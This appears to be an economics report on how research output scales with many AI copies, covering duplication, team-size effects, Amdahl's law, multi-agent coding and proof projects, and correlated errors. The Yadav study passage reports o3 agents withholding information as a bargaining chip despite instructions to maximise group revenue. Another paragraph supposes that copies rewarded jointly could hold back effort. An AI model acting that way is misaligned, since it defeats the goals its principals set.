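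They had more success with Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They measured progress by how much less computing power the program needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. The two series moved together less closely than in the American data, and they estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Doubling the number of tests therefore raised the pace of progress by about 31 per cent. The estimate could be wrong if developers ran more tests whenever they had a promising idea, and it covers the effect of adding tests rather than programmers.

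*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also uses ratios that contain λ for AI research, because the data do not identify λ separately. An AI company could measure λ directly by giving the same set of open problems to 100 copies of an AI and then, starting afresh, to 200, and comparing the number of distinct solutions. Both runs would start from the same past discoveries, so β could not affect the comparison.

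### When duplication is worth paying for

Some repetition is useful because first results are often wrong. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published experiments. They found a statistically significant effect in only 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the original studies.

Suppose one in ten hypotheses is true, and an experiment detects 80 per cent of true ones but also wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false ones. A positive result then has a 64 per cent chance of being right. If a second, independent experiment agrees, the chance rises to 97 per cent. The second team has discovered nothing new, but its work is valuable to someone deciding whether to build a factory around the result. This benefit depends on the two teams making independent errors, because a second experiment with the same hidden flaw as the first would repeat its mistake.

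Duplication also insures against failure. Every researcher in the 100-ideas example succeeds, but if each had only a 50 per cent chance, putting a second copy on an idea would raise the chance of finding it from 50 to 75 per cent. Putting that copy on an untouched idea would give a 50 per cent chance of finding that idea instead. Duplication is therefore the better use of the second copy if the first idea is more than twice as valuable as the untouched one.

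Even a successful discovery can be lost. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until other botanists reached similar results in 1900. Merton argued that a finding is more likely to enter science if several researchers discover it independently. AI copies that share a database have less need for such duplication, provided that they search the database.

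A single owner of all the copies could keep the useful repetition and cut much of the rest. Competing firms do too much overlapping research because each considers its own chance of success but not the discoveries it takes from others. With 100 researchers in the example, each finds 0.63 ideas on average if those who find the same idea share the credit, but one more researcher adds only 0.37 to the total. In Jones and Williams's model, firms that counted this loss would cut their research spending by a fraction 1 − λ, or by half if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams still conclude that the American economy probably does too little research overall, mainly because inventors capture only part of the value they create.

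The owner could also assign each copy a different idea. A hundred copies would then find all 100 ideas instead of 63. But a second hundred would find nothing new, because assigning ideas doesn't add to the 100 available. The owner could use these extra copies to check the first hundred's results.

Assigning researchers to different projects prevents duplication only if someone can tell in advance which projects overlap. The overlap is easy to see when two teams are studying the same named protein. It would have been much harder to see with Newton and Leibniz, who started from different problems and used different notation when they developed calculus.

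A company can't assign ideas to a competitor's AI copies, so companies can duplicate one another's work. Suppose five companies run 20 copies each, and each company spreads its copies over 20 different ideas from the same pool of 100, without knowing what the others have chosen. Together they find about 67 ideas, only four more than 100 researchers would find without coordinating.

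## How human teams lose or gain output per person as they grow

Assigning each researcher a different idea prevents duplication, but someone has to draw up the assignments, and the researchers have to tell one another what they found. Human teams have to do this work too. As a team grows, its members may spend more time communicating, waiting for one another and training newcomers, and each may put in less effort. But they can also specialise, which raises output per person.

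### Lost coordination and lost effort

In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how well people could push or pull a load. His comparison of groups with individuals made him famous among psychologists, although it was only a secondary aim, according to Kravitz and Martin's *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986). The best-known figures appear in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* by Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979). One person pulled a rope with an average force of 63 kg, three people with 160 kg, and eight with 248 kg. Eight people pulled slightly less than four times as hard as one.

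The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave two reasons why a group may fall short of its potential. Its members may lose coordination, pulling at different moments or in different directions, or they may lose motivation, pulling less hard than they can. He also noticed that the shortfall in Ringelmann's data was proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Groups of three, which contain three pairs, fell 29 kg short of their potential, and groups of eight, which contain 28 pairs, fell 256 kg short. Both shortfalls are between 9 and 10 kg per pair. The pattern can't hold for much larger groups, because at 9 kg per pair a group of 15 would exert no force.

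In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues repeated Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment with students, using footrests to prevent slipping. Groups of three pulled at 82 per cent of their potential and groups of six at 78 per cent, so the loss levelled off. In a second experiment, blindfolded students believed that others were pulling with them, but the others were only pretending. This ruled out coordination losses, yet students who thought they were in a group of three or six still pulled at only about 85 per cent of their solo strength. Most of the loss in these groups therefore seems to have come from reduced effort, though the two experiments differed slightly in procedure.

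Poor coordination mattered more than reduced effort when Latane and colleagues asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Groups of six produced 36 per cent of their potential sound. Students who shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them reached 74 per cent. Reduced effort therefore accounts for 26 of the 64 percentage points lost, and poor coordination, such as voices being out of time, accounts for the other 38. The researchers suggest that people held back because nobody could tell who had contributed what. If six people share the credit equally, each receives a sixth of the reward for any extra effort.

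AI copies can coordinate poorly, just as people can. They have less reason than people to hold back effort, since they do not get tired and their owner can log what each one does. But if developers train a group of copies by rewarding only the joint result, each copy's effort has little effect on its reward, and the copies could hold back too.

### Communication links and late projects

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what became known as Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

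In his example, three programmers have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months. After two months they have completed only the first quarter. If the other estimates are right, nine person-months of work remain, and the three would finish a month late. The manager adds two programmers, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. Only two people make progress that month, so seven person-months remain. Five people can do that in 1.4 months, so the job would still finish sooner than with the original three.

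But the manager also has to divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and makes testing take longer. If these losses add up to three person-months, the larger team finishes no sooner than the original one would have. If they add up to more, it finishes later, which is Brooks's law. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

A firm that uses AI workers can avoid the month of training by duplicating a worker that already knows the project, along with its context. All five workers could start at once and finish the remaining nine person-months in 1.8 months. If dividing the job again added one person-month, they would need two months and finish exactly at the deadline. Workers would still have to wait where steps have a fixed order. Brooks compared such jobs to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women take part.

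Brooks's other concern was communication. If everyone in a team of n people has to talk to everyone else, there are

n(n − 1)/2

links between them. That makes 45 links for ten people and 4,950 for 100. Suppose each link takes half an hour a week from both people, and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of ten, each person spends 4.5 hours communicating. In a team of 41, each spends 20 hours, and the 41st person adds nothing to the total time left for work. A team of 100 could not even keep up with its conversations.

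Organisations avoid most of these links through hierarchy. If a firm puts 100 people into ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 450 links within teams and 45 between leaders. The total of 495 is a tenth of the 4,950 links needed if everyone talked to everyone. However, most people then hear news from other teams second-hand, and each leader has to maintain 18 links, while other team members have nine.

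Modular design reduces how much people need to talk. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed dividing programs into modules that hide their inner workings. A programmer who uses someone else's module needs to know only what it accepts and what it returns. However, somebody has to define these inputs and outputs before the work starts, and a mistake in them affects everyone who relies on them. This is harder in research, where people often learn how the parts of a problem fit together only as they work on it.

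### When specialisation stops paying

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy combined the gains and costs of larger teams in a 1992 model. Each member of a team of n people does 1/n of the tasks and becomes better at them by concentrating on fewer. Output per person is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is the output from specialised work, H is general knowledge and C is the cost of coordination per person. It pays to enlarge the team until the gain from further specialisation no longer exceeds the additional cost of coordination.

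Suppose B is 10√n and C is n. Someone working alone produces 9 units. Output per person peaks at 25 units in a team of 25 and falls to zero in a team of 100, where coordination costs cancel out all the gains. If the cost of coordination falls by half, the best team size rises to 100 and output per person doubles to 50. An increase in general knowledge has a similar effect, because it makes each specialist's work more valuable.

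Becker and Murphy argued that the size of the market, which Adam Smith said limits specialisation, is not the only limit. They pointed to most large cities, which have many paediatricians with nearly the same skills. If the market were the only limit, those doctors would divide the work more finely.

Both terms of the theoretical model change for AI workers. Coordination may become easier, which favours larger teams. But people benefit from specialising largely because a skill takes time to learn, and that time is more useful the more they use the skill. Copies of one AI model already have the same skills, so they gain less from dividing up the tasks. The theoretical model alone does not determine which change matters more.

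### Conflicting evidence from open-source software

Open-source projects keep a public record of every batch of code changes, called a commit, so researchers can compare a team's size with its output.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They counted commits and active developers in five-day periods. Commits rose in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

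Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) found the opposite in 58 popular projects, each with at least 50 developers. They counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output as the number of characters of code changed each week. In a team twice as large, output per member was about 45 per cent lower, so the team produced only 10 per cent more. When they counted only the developers active that week, output per developer was 22 per cent lower.

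Scholtes and his co-authors objected to counting commits to measure output, because every active developer makes at least one by definition, and developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts. Measuring over short periods may also be misleading. Just before a release, more developers may be active and each may work harder, which would look like a benefit of size.

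In their reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette attributed much of the disagreement to the choice of projects. Most of their projects were small, and output stopped rising more than proportionally with team size above 30 to 50 active developers. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying both methods to both samples in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024). The table shows the number of projects in which output rose more than proportionally with team size.

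| Method | 2014 sample, mostly small projects | 2016 sample, large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day method, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Five-day method, with all periods included | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| 295-day method, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| 295-day method, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Each published method gives nearly the same result for both samples, so the conflict comes more from the methods than from the projects. Gut and Goldman found a flaw in each method. The five-day method left out periods in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant, and these were often periods when extra developers made little difference. The 295-day method included the start of each project, when founders may upload a lot of code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look very productive. Correcting both flaws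 narrows the gap, but the five-day method still shows more-than-proportional growth in 85 per cent of all the projects, compared with 37 per cent for the 295-day method.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, made a more careful comparison, though not a fully independent one, because they included all three researchers from the 2016 study. They selected 201 projects to cover team sizes from 2 to 1,711 and tried eight measures of output. Members of a team twice as large each produced 13 to 21 per cent less, so the whole team produced 58 to 74 per cent more. Among teams whose members edited the code of the same number of colleagues equally often, the loss per member was 22 to 30 per cent. But team size alone explained at most 11 per cent of the variation in output per member, so a manager could not use it to predict how a particular team would do.

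These figures also don't show what would happen if a manager doubled a team. People join open-source projects when they like, and a popular project may attract many casual contributors who would do little in a team of any size. Companies assign their staff, but they may put more people on difficult projects. Luigi Lavazza and co-authors, whom Gut and Goldman cite, studied industry data and in most cases could not detect any effect of scale.

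Sornette and colleagues suggest two ways in which larger groups could produce more per person. The first is that one developer's commit may prompt commits from others, for instance by adding a function they can build on. This could also happen among AI copies. The second is that a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. This doesn't apply to copies of a single model, because they are all equally able.

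### Teams in science and invention

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Papers by teams received 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Teams kept an advantage when the researchers excluded self-citations.

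A team paper with 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper has fewer citations per author if it has more than three authors. This does not show that teams are less productive per person, because scientists who share the work can contribute to more papers each year. The citation advantage may also come from the idea rather than from teamwork, since scientists choose their collaborators and a promising idea may attract more of them.

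Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) removed part of this problem by comparing the same people's work alone and in different teams, using 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Teams still had a clear advantage, but it shrank when their members had very different citation records. At the typical elasticity of substitution of 0.5 mentioned earlier, a team's impact is close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual scores. The harmonic mean is 15 for scores of 10 and 30, compared with 20 for two scores of 20. A team of identical copies would avoid this loss. The comparison accounts for people's ability but not for the quality of their ideas, and scientists may save their best ideas for large collaborations.

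Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) asked what kind of work teams of different sizes do. They used a disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of its sources or together with them:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, j the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and k the number that cite only the sources. If i is 6, j is 2 and k is 12, D is 0.2. A score near 1 suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a score near −1 suggests that it built on that work.

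Wu and his co-authors studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, and found that small teams tended to disrupt existing ideas while large teams tended to develop them. As team size grew from one author to 50, papers' disruption ranking fell by 70 percentiles. Most of the difference remained when the researchers compared the same people's work in small and large teams.

Critics doubt that the index measures disruption. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli point out that it tends to fall as reference lists get longer, because later papers are then more likely to cite at least one of the listed sources. In their analysis, the link between team size and disruption was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more.

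Vincent Holst and co-authors raised another objection in 2024. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it. Holst and co-authors were criticising a study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who had used the index to argue that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains after they allow for such papers, but this concerns the trend over time and does not settle the dispute over team size.

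If small teams do produce more disruptive work, a firm with 1,000 AI copies could split them into 200 independent groups of five to look for new approaches. It could then combine the copies into larger groups to develop the best ones.

### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 paper, Benjamin Jones attributed the growth of teams to what he called the burden of knowledge. Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what earlier generations discovered, and there is more to learn every year. They can study for longer, or they can learn a smaller part of the field, in which case they need colleagues who know the rest.

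Suppose someone can master a whole field in ten years. If the field's knowledge grows fourfold and people still study for ten years, it takes four specialists to cover the field. Teams then grow because research has become harder, and a team of four may achieve no more than one person did before.

American patent records since 1975 fit this account. Jones found that inventors were becoming more specialised, working in larger teams and getting their first patent later in life. Fields with more prior knowledge also had larger teams and more specialised inventors, although inventors in those fields did not get their first patent at an older age than others.

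This reason for teamwork largely disappears when every copy has all the knowledge in the model's weights. A project that used to need a chemist, a statistician and a programmer may need only one copy. Two more copies would add working time but no expertise.

Some knowledge, such as last week's test results or a company's own code, is not in a model's weights, so a copy has to read it into its limited context. If a project's records do not fit, the copies have to divide them up as human specialists would. But a copy can read its share in minutes, and the firm can then duplicate that copy along with everything it has read.

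Human teams that work alongside the copies may grow before they shrink. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory where, as in Lucas's firm, a leader with limited attention directs the work, which is done by people and AI. Cheaper AI lets the laboratory take on more work, but it also does tasks that people used to do. In the paper's main example, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. If AI can eventually do every task except the leader's, the number of people under the leader more than doubles by the time AI does half the tasks. It peaks at about 6.5 times its original level when AI does 93 per cent of them, and then falls to zero.

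Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and found no detectable effect of AI on their team sizes up to the end of 2025. He attributes this to how few of them were using AI agents by then.

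## How AI agents divide work, and when more of them stop helping

An AI agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A firm can put several agents on one job, but most jobs include steps that agents cannot share out. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the consequence in 1967, when he was writing about machines with several processors. If n agents can split a share p of a job evenly and have to do the rest in sequence, they finish it faster than a single agent by a factor of

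S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and agents can split 90 of those hours. A hundred agents then need 0.9 hours for that part plus the ten hours that can't be split, so they finish 9.2 times faster than one agent. A second hundred would save another 27 minutes. The job takes at least ten hours however many agents work on it, so the speed-up never exceeds 10 times.

| Share of the job that agents can split | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
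|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Amdahl's law has the same form as the CES function at σ = 0.5, with the serial share of the job in place of capital's weight. A job that is 40 per cent serial can therefore run at most 2.5 times as fast, the same limit as for the firm whose capital had a weight of 0.4.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law applies when the job grows with the number of agents, so it suits a firm that has more separate work waiting, such as a backlog of insurance claims. If 100 agents spend one hour on serial steps and nine hours on work they can split, they finish in ten hours what would take one agent 901 hours, a speedup of about 90 times.

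Amdahl also left out the cost of coordination. Neil Gunther's universal scalability law adds a term for the number of pairs of workers:

S = n / (1 + a(n − 1) + b·n(n − 1))

When b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and a is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If a is 0.1 and b is only 0.001, the speed-up peaks at 6.3 times with 30 agents and falls to 4.8 times with 100.

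### Teams of up to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had a programming job with 20 subtasks. In the most divisible version, 18 subtasks were independent of one another. In the mixed version ten were independent, and in the most serial version 16 depended on others. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

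When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained most on the divisible jobs, with a median speed-up of 2.2 times, and almost nothing on the serial ones, as the law predicts. The law's upper limit is 1.8 times for two agents and 3.6 times for five. Teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell short of these limits, while Claude teams came close.

In a second experiment, the agents had to divide the work themselves. Across all the jobs, the median speed-up was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for assigned tasks, so a typical self-organised team took about 14 per cent longer than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files others had finished, and started subtasks before the code they relied on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

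The one advantage of self-organised teams was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. In each round, the average wait for the slowest agent was 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when tasks were fixed. The time saved was too little to make up for the conflicts. Larger self-organised teams also used more tokens without working any faster. Even with assigned tasks, teams on serial jobs used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times faster.

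### One agent or several on the same budget

These tests measured speed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams also succeed at more tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and maximum number of reasoning steps. Some teams worked independently, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Others reported to a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. The study used nine models of the 2025 generation, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

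| Type of task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so a team with a coordinator succeeded at 63 per cent of the financial tasks. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied the firm's operations. In Minecraft, an agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and then crafting the wall. Teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used up their budget on messages.

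Kim and colleagues also estimated that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is less left to improve and coordination takes as much effort as before. This threshold is uncertain because it depends on their estimate of the direct effect of team size, which they could not distinguish from zero. There are also exceptions on both sides. On office work, teams whose agents held discussions did 6 per cent better than a single agent that already succeeded at 63 per cent of tasks. On command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded at only 34 per cent, teams with a coordinator did 19 per cent worse.

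The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they meant that a team's members had to share the steps that a single agent had to itself. A firm that adds a copy normally adds the computing power to run it. The 70 per cent loss in Minecraft therefore shows that dividing a fixed budget can be very wasteful, but not that three extra agents with their own budgets would do harm.

### From ten agents to twenty

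In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) increased the amount of work with the size of the team. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sharing was free, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Ten agents played for 20 rounds in the main experiment, which the researchers then repeated with 20 agents.

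| Model | Tasks completed by 10 agents | Tasks completed by 20 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 1.6 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 2.1 |
| Perfect play | 204 | 400 | 2.0 |

Doubling the number of agents less than doubled the output of most models. The exceptions, such as o3, had very low output with the smaller group. DeepSeek-R1's results varied too much between runs to tell whether its output rose or fell. With all eight models, agents in the larger group more often failed to hand in tasks for which they already had everything they needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents handed in nearly all such tasks in groups of 10 but only 73 per cent in groups of 20.

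Some of the lost output came from agents that withheld information. Ten o3 agents reached 95 per cent of the perfect score when software answered every request automatically, but only 15 per cent when software made the requests and the agents had to answer them. o3 agents described information as a bargaining chip in their written reasoning. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled their output. These copies bargained with one another even though they had identical weights and a common objective, whereas Imas and colleagues expect copies to coordinate well partly because they can pursue a common objective.

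Costs can also rise with team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build the same web applications, all using the model Kimi K2 Turbo. Each agent used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight, which they call the most efficient size. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent built each application most cheaply. Their scaling test did not measure whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner, and at least one of these would be needed to justify the extra cost.

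### Building the same feature twice

Research gives agents more freedom to choose what to do, and therefore more chances to choose the same thing. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces a case of this in CORAL, a system whose agents pick their own experiments and share notes. Four agents were rewriting a program that reads XML files. Two of them started from the same version, added the same check and got the same score, two minutes apart. Both noticed the overlap. One then posted a note claiming the next feature, but the other had last checked the notes before it was posted, and built the same feature. Within 13 minutes, both agents had built the same two features, and neither duplicate improved the best score.

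Zhang and colleagues' own system has an Advisor, an agent that reads a summary of all results and gives each worker a different experiment. In one test, they had the Advisor write assignments but withheld them from the workers. In each of three runs, all three workers at some point built the same text-decoding feature, as one might expect of copies with the same weights and starting point. Across two tasks, withholding the assignments cut progress by 10 to 84 per cent. The Advisor used less than 0.6 per cent of all tokens, so this coordination took little compute.

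Agents also do worse if they cannot learn from one another's results. In Gao, Fang and Zitnik's *AutoScientists* (2026), nine agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on biomedical and machine-learning problems. They posted proposals in a shared forum, criticised them before running any experiments, and recorded what failed. When the researchers cut off all sharing, the score on a problem about communication between cells fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but the score on a problem about drugs that can disturb the heartbeat fell only from 0.87 to 0.85.

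In a test on training a small language model, the nine agents needed 34 experiments to reach a level that a single agent reached after 65. From a better starting point, they found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The nine agents used more tokens, so they saved experiments but not total computing power.

Agents don't always do better when they can see everything. When Zhang and colleagues let workers read the full record and one another's code, the final program took 1,336 processor cycles to run, compared with an average of 1,112 when workers saw only their own assignment and results. This is compatible with the finding in *AutoScientists* if only whoever chooses the next experiment needs to know what others have tried. The agents in *AutoScientists* need the record because they choose their own experiments, whereas workers under an Advisor don't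 choose and are distracted by reading it.

### Hundreds of agents on one program

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, put hundreds of agents on a single project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. To prevent two agents from taking the same task, each had to lock the file while using it. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got only as much done as two or three.

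Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent read it. This removed the queue, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard parts.

Cursor succeeded by dividing its agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each finished one task without coordinating with other workers. Planners could start more planners for parts of the project, which kept planning from becoming a bottleneck. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work because it slowed them down. Arranged this way, agents running mainly on GPT-5.2 wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. However, lines of code are a poor measure of output, and Cursor did not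 build the browser again with fewer agents for comparison.

Agents that divide work well at one stage of a project can duplicate it at the next. In February 2026 the researcher Nicholas Carlini described a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. While the compiler was failing many small tests, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. This was in effect one enormous test, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

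Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an existing compiler and a random selection of files with the new one. The agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build Linux. The agents and the program did not change, so the marginal product of the sixteenth agent depended on how Carlini had divided the testing.

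### Why agents could divide a long proof

One of the largest jobs that agents have completed is a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

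The first agents on the Fermat project made some progress but lost track of the project as it grew, according to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Code from these first agents makes up only about 7 per cent of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that arranges the theorems in a graph of which ones depend on which. Agents could use the graph to see what others had already proved and what was ready to work on. Each theorem also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results to reuse.

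Prove2Me stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof, which can reduce the amount of work that must be done serially. Suppose theorem B relies on theorem A. Once someone has stated A precisely, one agent can prove B by assuming A while another agent proves A. Parnas's modules work the same way. B still depends on A, so if A turns out to be false, the work on B may be wasted.

Lean also checks every proof automatically, so an agent that uses A doesn't need to trust the agent that proved it, and a mistake in one proof can't spread unnoticed to the others. In most jobs, people still have to review the work.

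The project also had the advantage of a known proof. Andrew Wiles had spent years working out how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents translated a known argument into a form that a computer can check, so they could list most of the intermediate goals early on. In research on an open question, nobody has such a list at first, so fewer agents can start at once.

Dozens of agents had written the proof. Two months later, Anthropic reproduced it with 1,000 agents, which used general tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. So a team of that size can work on one proof without a platform built for mathematics. But the model was also newer, so comparing the two runs does not show how much the additional agents contributed.

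### How copies and people keep up with one another

Brooks's law applies less to agents than to people, because new agents don't need a month of training. Lin reports that new agents could make progress on the browser even after it had grown to a million lines of code.

Two copies of an agent begin to know different things as soon as they start working, because each has its own context. A copy learns what the others are doing only if it checks or if the software sends it that information. People in an office pick up some of this with little effort, by overhearing a conversation or asking a question across the desk. The CORAL agent that duplicated its colleague's work had access to the note in which the colleague claimed the feature, but had not read it in time.

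Outdated information does more damage in larger teams. Suppose each agent starts a new task every 30 minutes, and the others take three minutes to notice which task it has chosen. During those three minutes, an average of 0.4 other agents choose a task in a team of five, compared with about ten in a team of 100. If only a few tasks look attractive, several agents will probably pick the same one. Checking for updates more often shortens the delay but uses more tokens. Locking the task list removes the delay but makes agents queue, as happened at Cursor. A planner that assigns tasks avoids both problems, as long as it can create tasks as fast as the workers finish them.

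### Laboratory results and newer deployments

The controlled experiments are less encouraging than the deployments, possibly because they tested weaker models. Kim and colleagues' newest models and all of Yadav and colleagues' models date from 2025, whereas the Fermat agents ran on a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The jobs also differed. A task with 20 short subtasks leaves little work to divide among agents, while a proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems can occupy dozens of them for days.

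But better models cannot be the whole explanation. Cursor and the Fermat team both failed at first and succeeded after they reorganised the work. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, teams that had been slower than a single agent became faster than one when someone assigned the tasks in advance. So poor organisation probably causes many of the losses in the experiments, and firms can fix it without waiting for better models.

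The deployments, by contrast, show that large teams can finish large jobs, but they don't compare teams of different sizes on the same job, which a firm would need to decide whether to run 50 agents or 500. Companies also have little reason to publicise projects on which hundreds of agents achieved nothing. Zhang and colleagues do describe an unproductive stretch in a CORAL run that used a billion tokens. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, and from then on the agents mostly declared their solution optimal and waited.

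The best evidence on team size with recent models also comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran their own system on GPT-5.5 with 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers and the same total number of tokens. On the task of speeding up a small program, one worker took 98 hours and 15 workers took 15 hours, 6.6 times faster, and the final programs were almost equally good. On four larger programming tasks, 15 workers were 7.3 times faster on average, but the number of workers that gave the best result varied from one to seven. Most of these figures come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the variation.

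The times fit Amdahl's law fairly well. At every team size, they suggest that about 90 to 95 per cent of the job could be divided among the workers. If that share stayed the same in larger teams, 100 workers would finish between 9 and 17 times faster than one, and no team of any size would finish more than about 20 times faster. A firm with 1,000 agents would then get far more done by running dozens of such projects side by side than by putting every agent on one, if it has that many projects worth doing.

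## Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

A firm can give all its copies the same question and accept the majority's answer, instead of dividing a job among them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that every judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75 per cent in a group of 11, and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

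Copies of one model are rarely independent. Suppose each copy is again right 60 per cent of the time, but a third of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. Each copy is right 22 per cent of the time on those questions and 79 per cent of the time on the others. A majority vote of many copies is then almost always wrong on the tempting questions and almost always right on the rest, so its accuracy levels off at 67 per cent however many copies vote.

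### How many independent agents a group is worth

Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. (It has nothing to do with the ρ in the CES function.) If each of N copies is right with probability p, the share of them that are right varies from question to question, with a variance of

p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

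For independent copies, the variance would be only p(1 − p)/N. The effective number of agents is the number of independent copies that would have the same variance as the group:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the example with tempting questions, ρ is 0.3, so 100 copies are worth 3.3 independent ones. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even a million copies are worth no more than 3.33.

| Correlation ρ | Worth of 10 copies | Worth of 100 copies | Limit |
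|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

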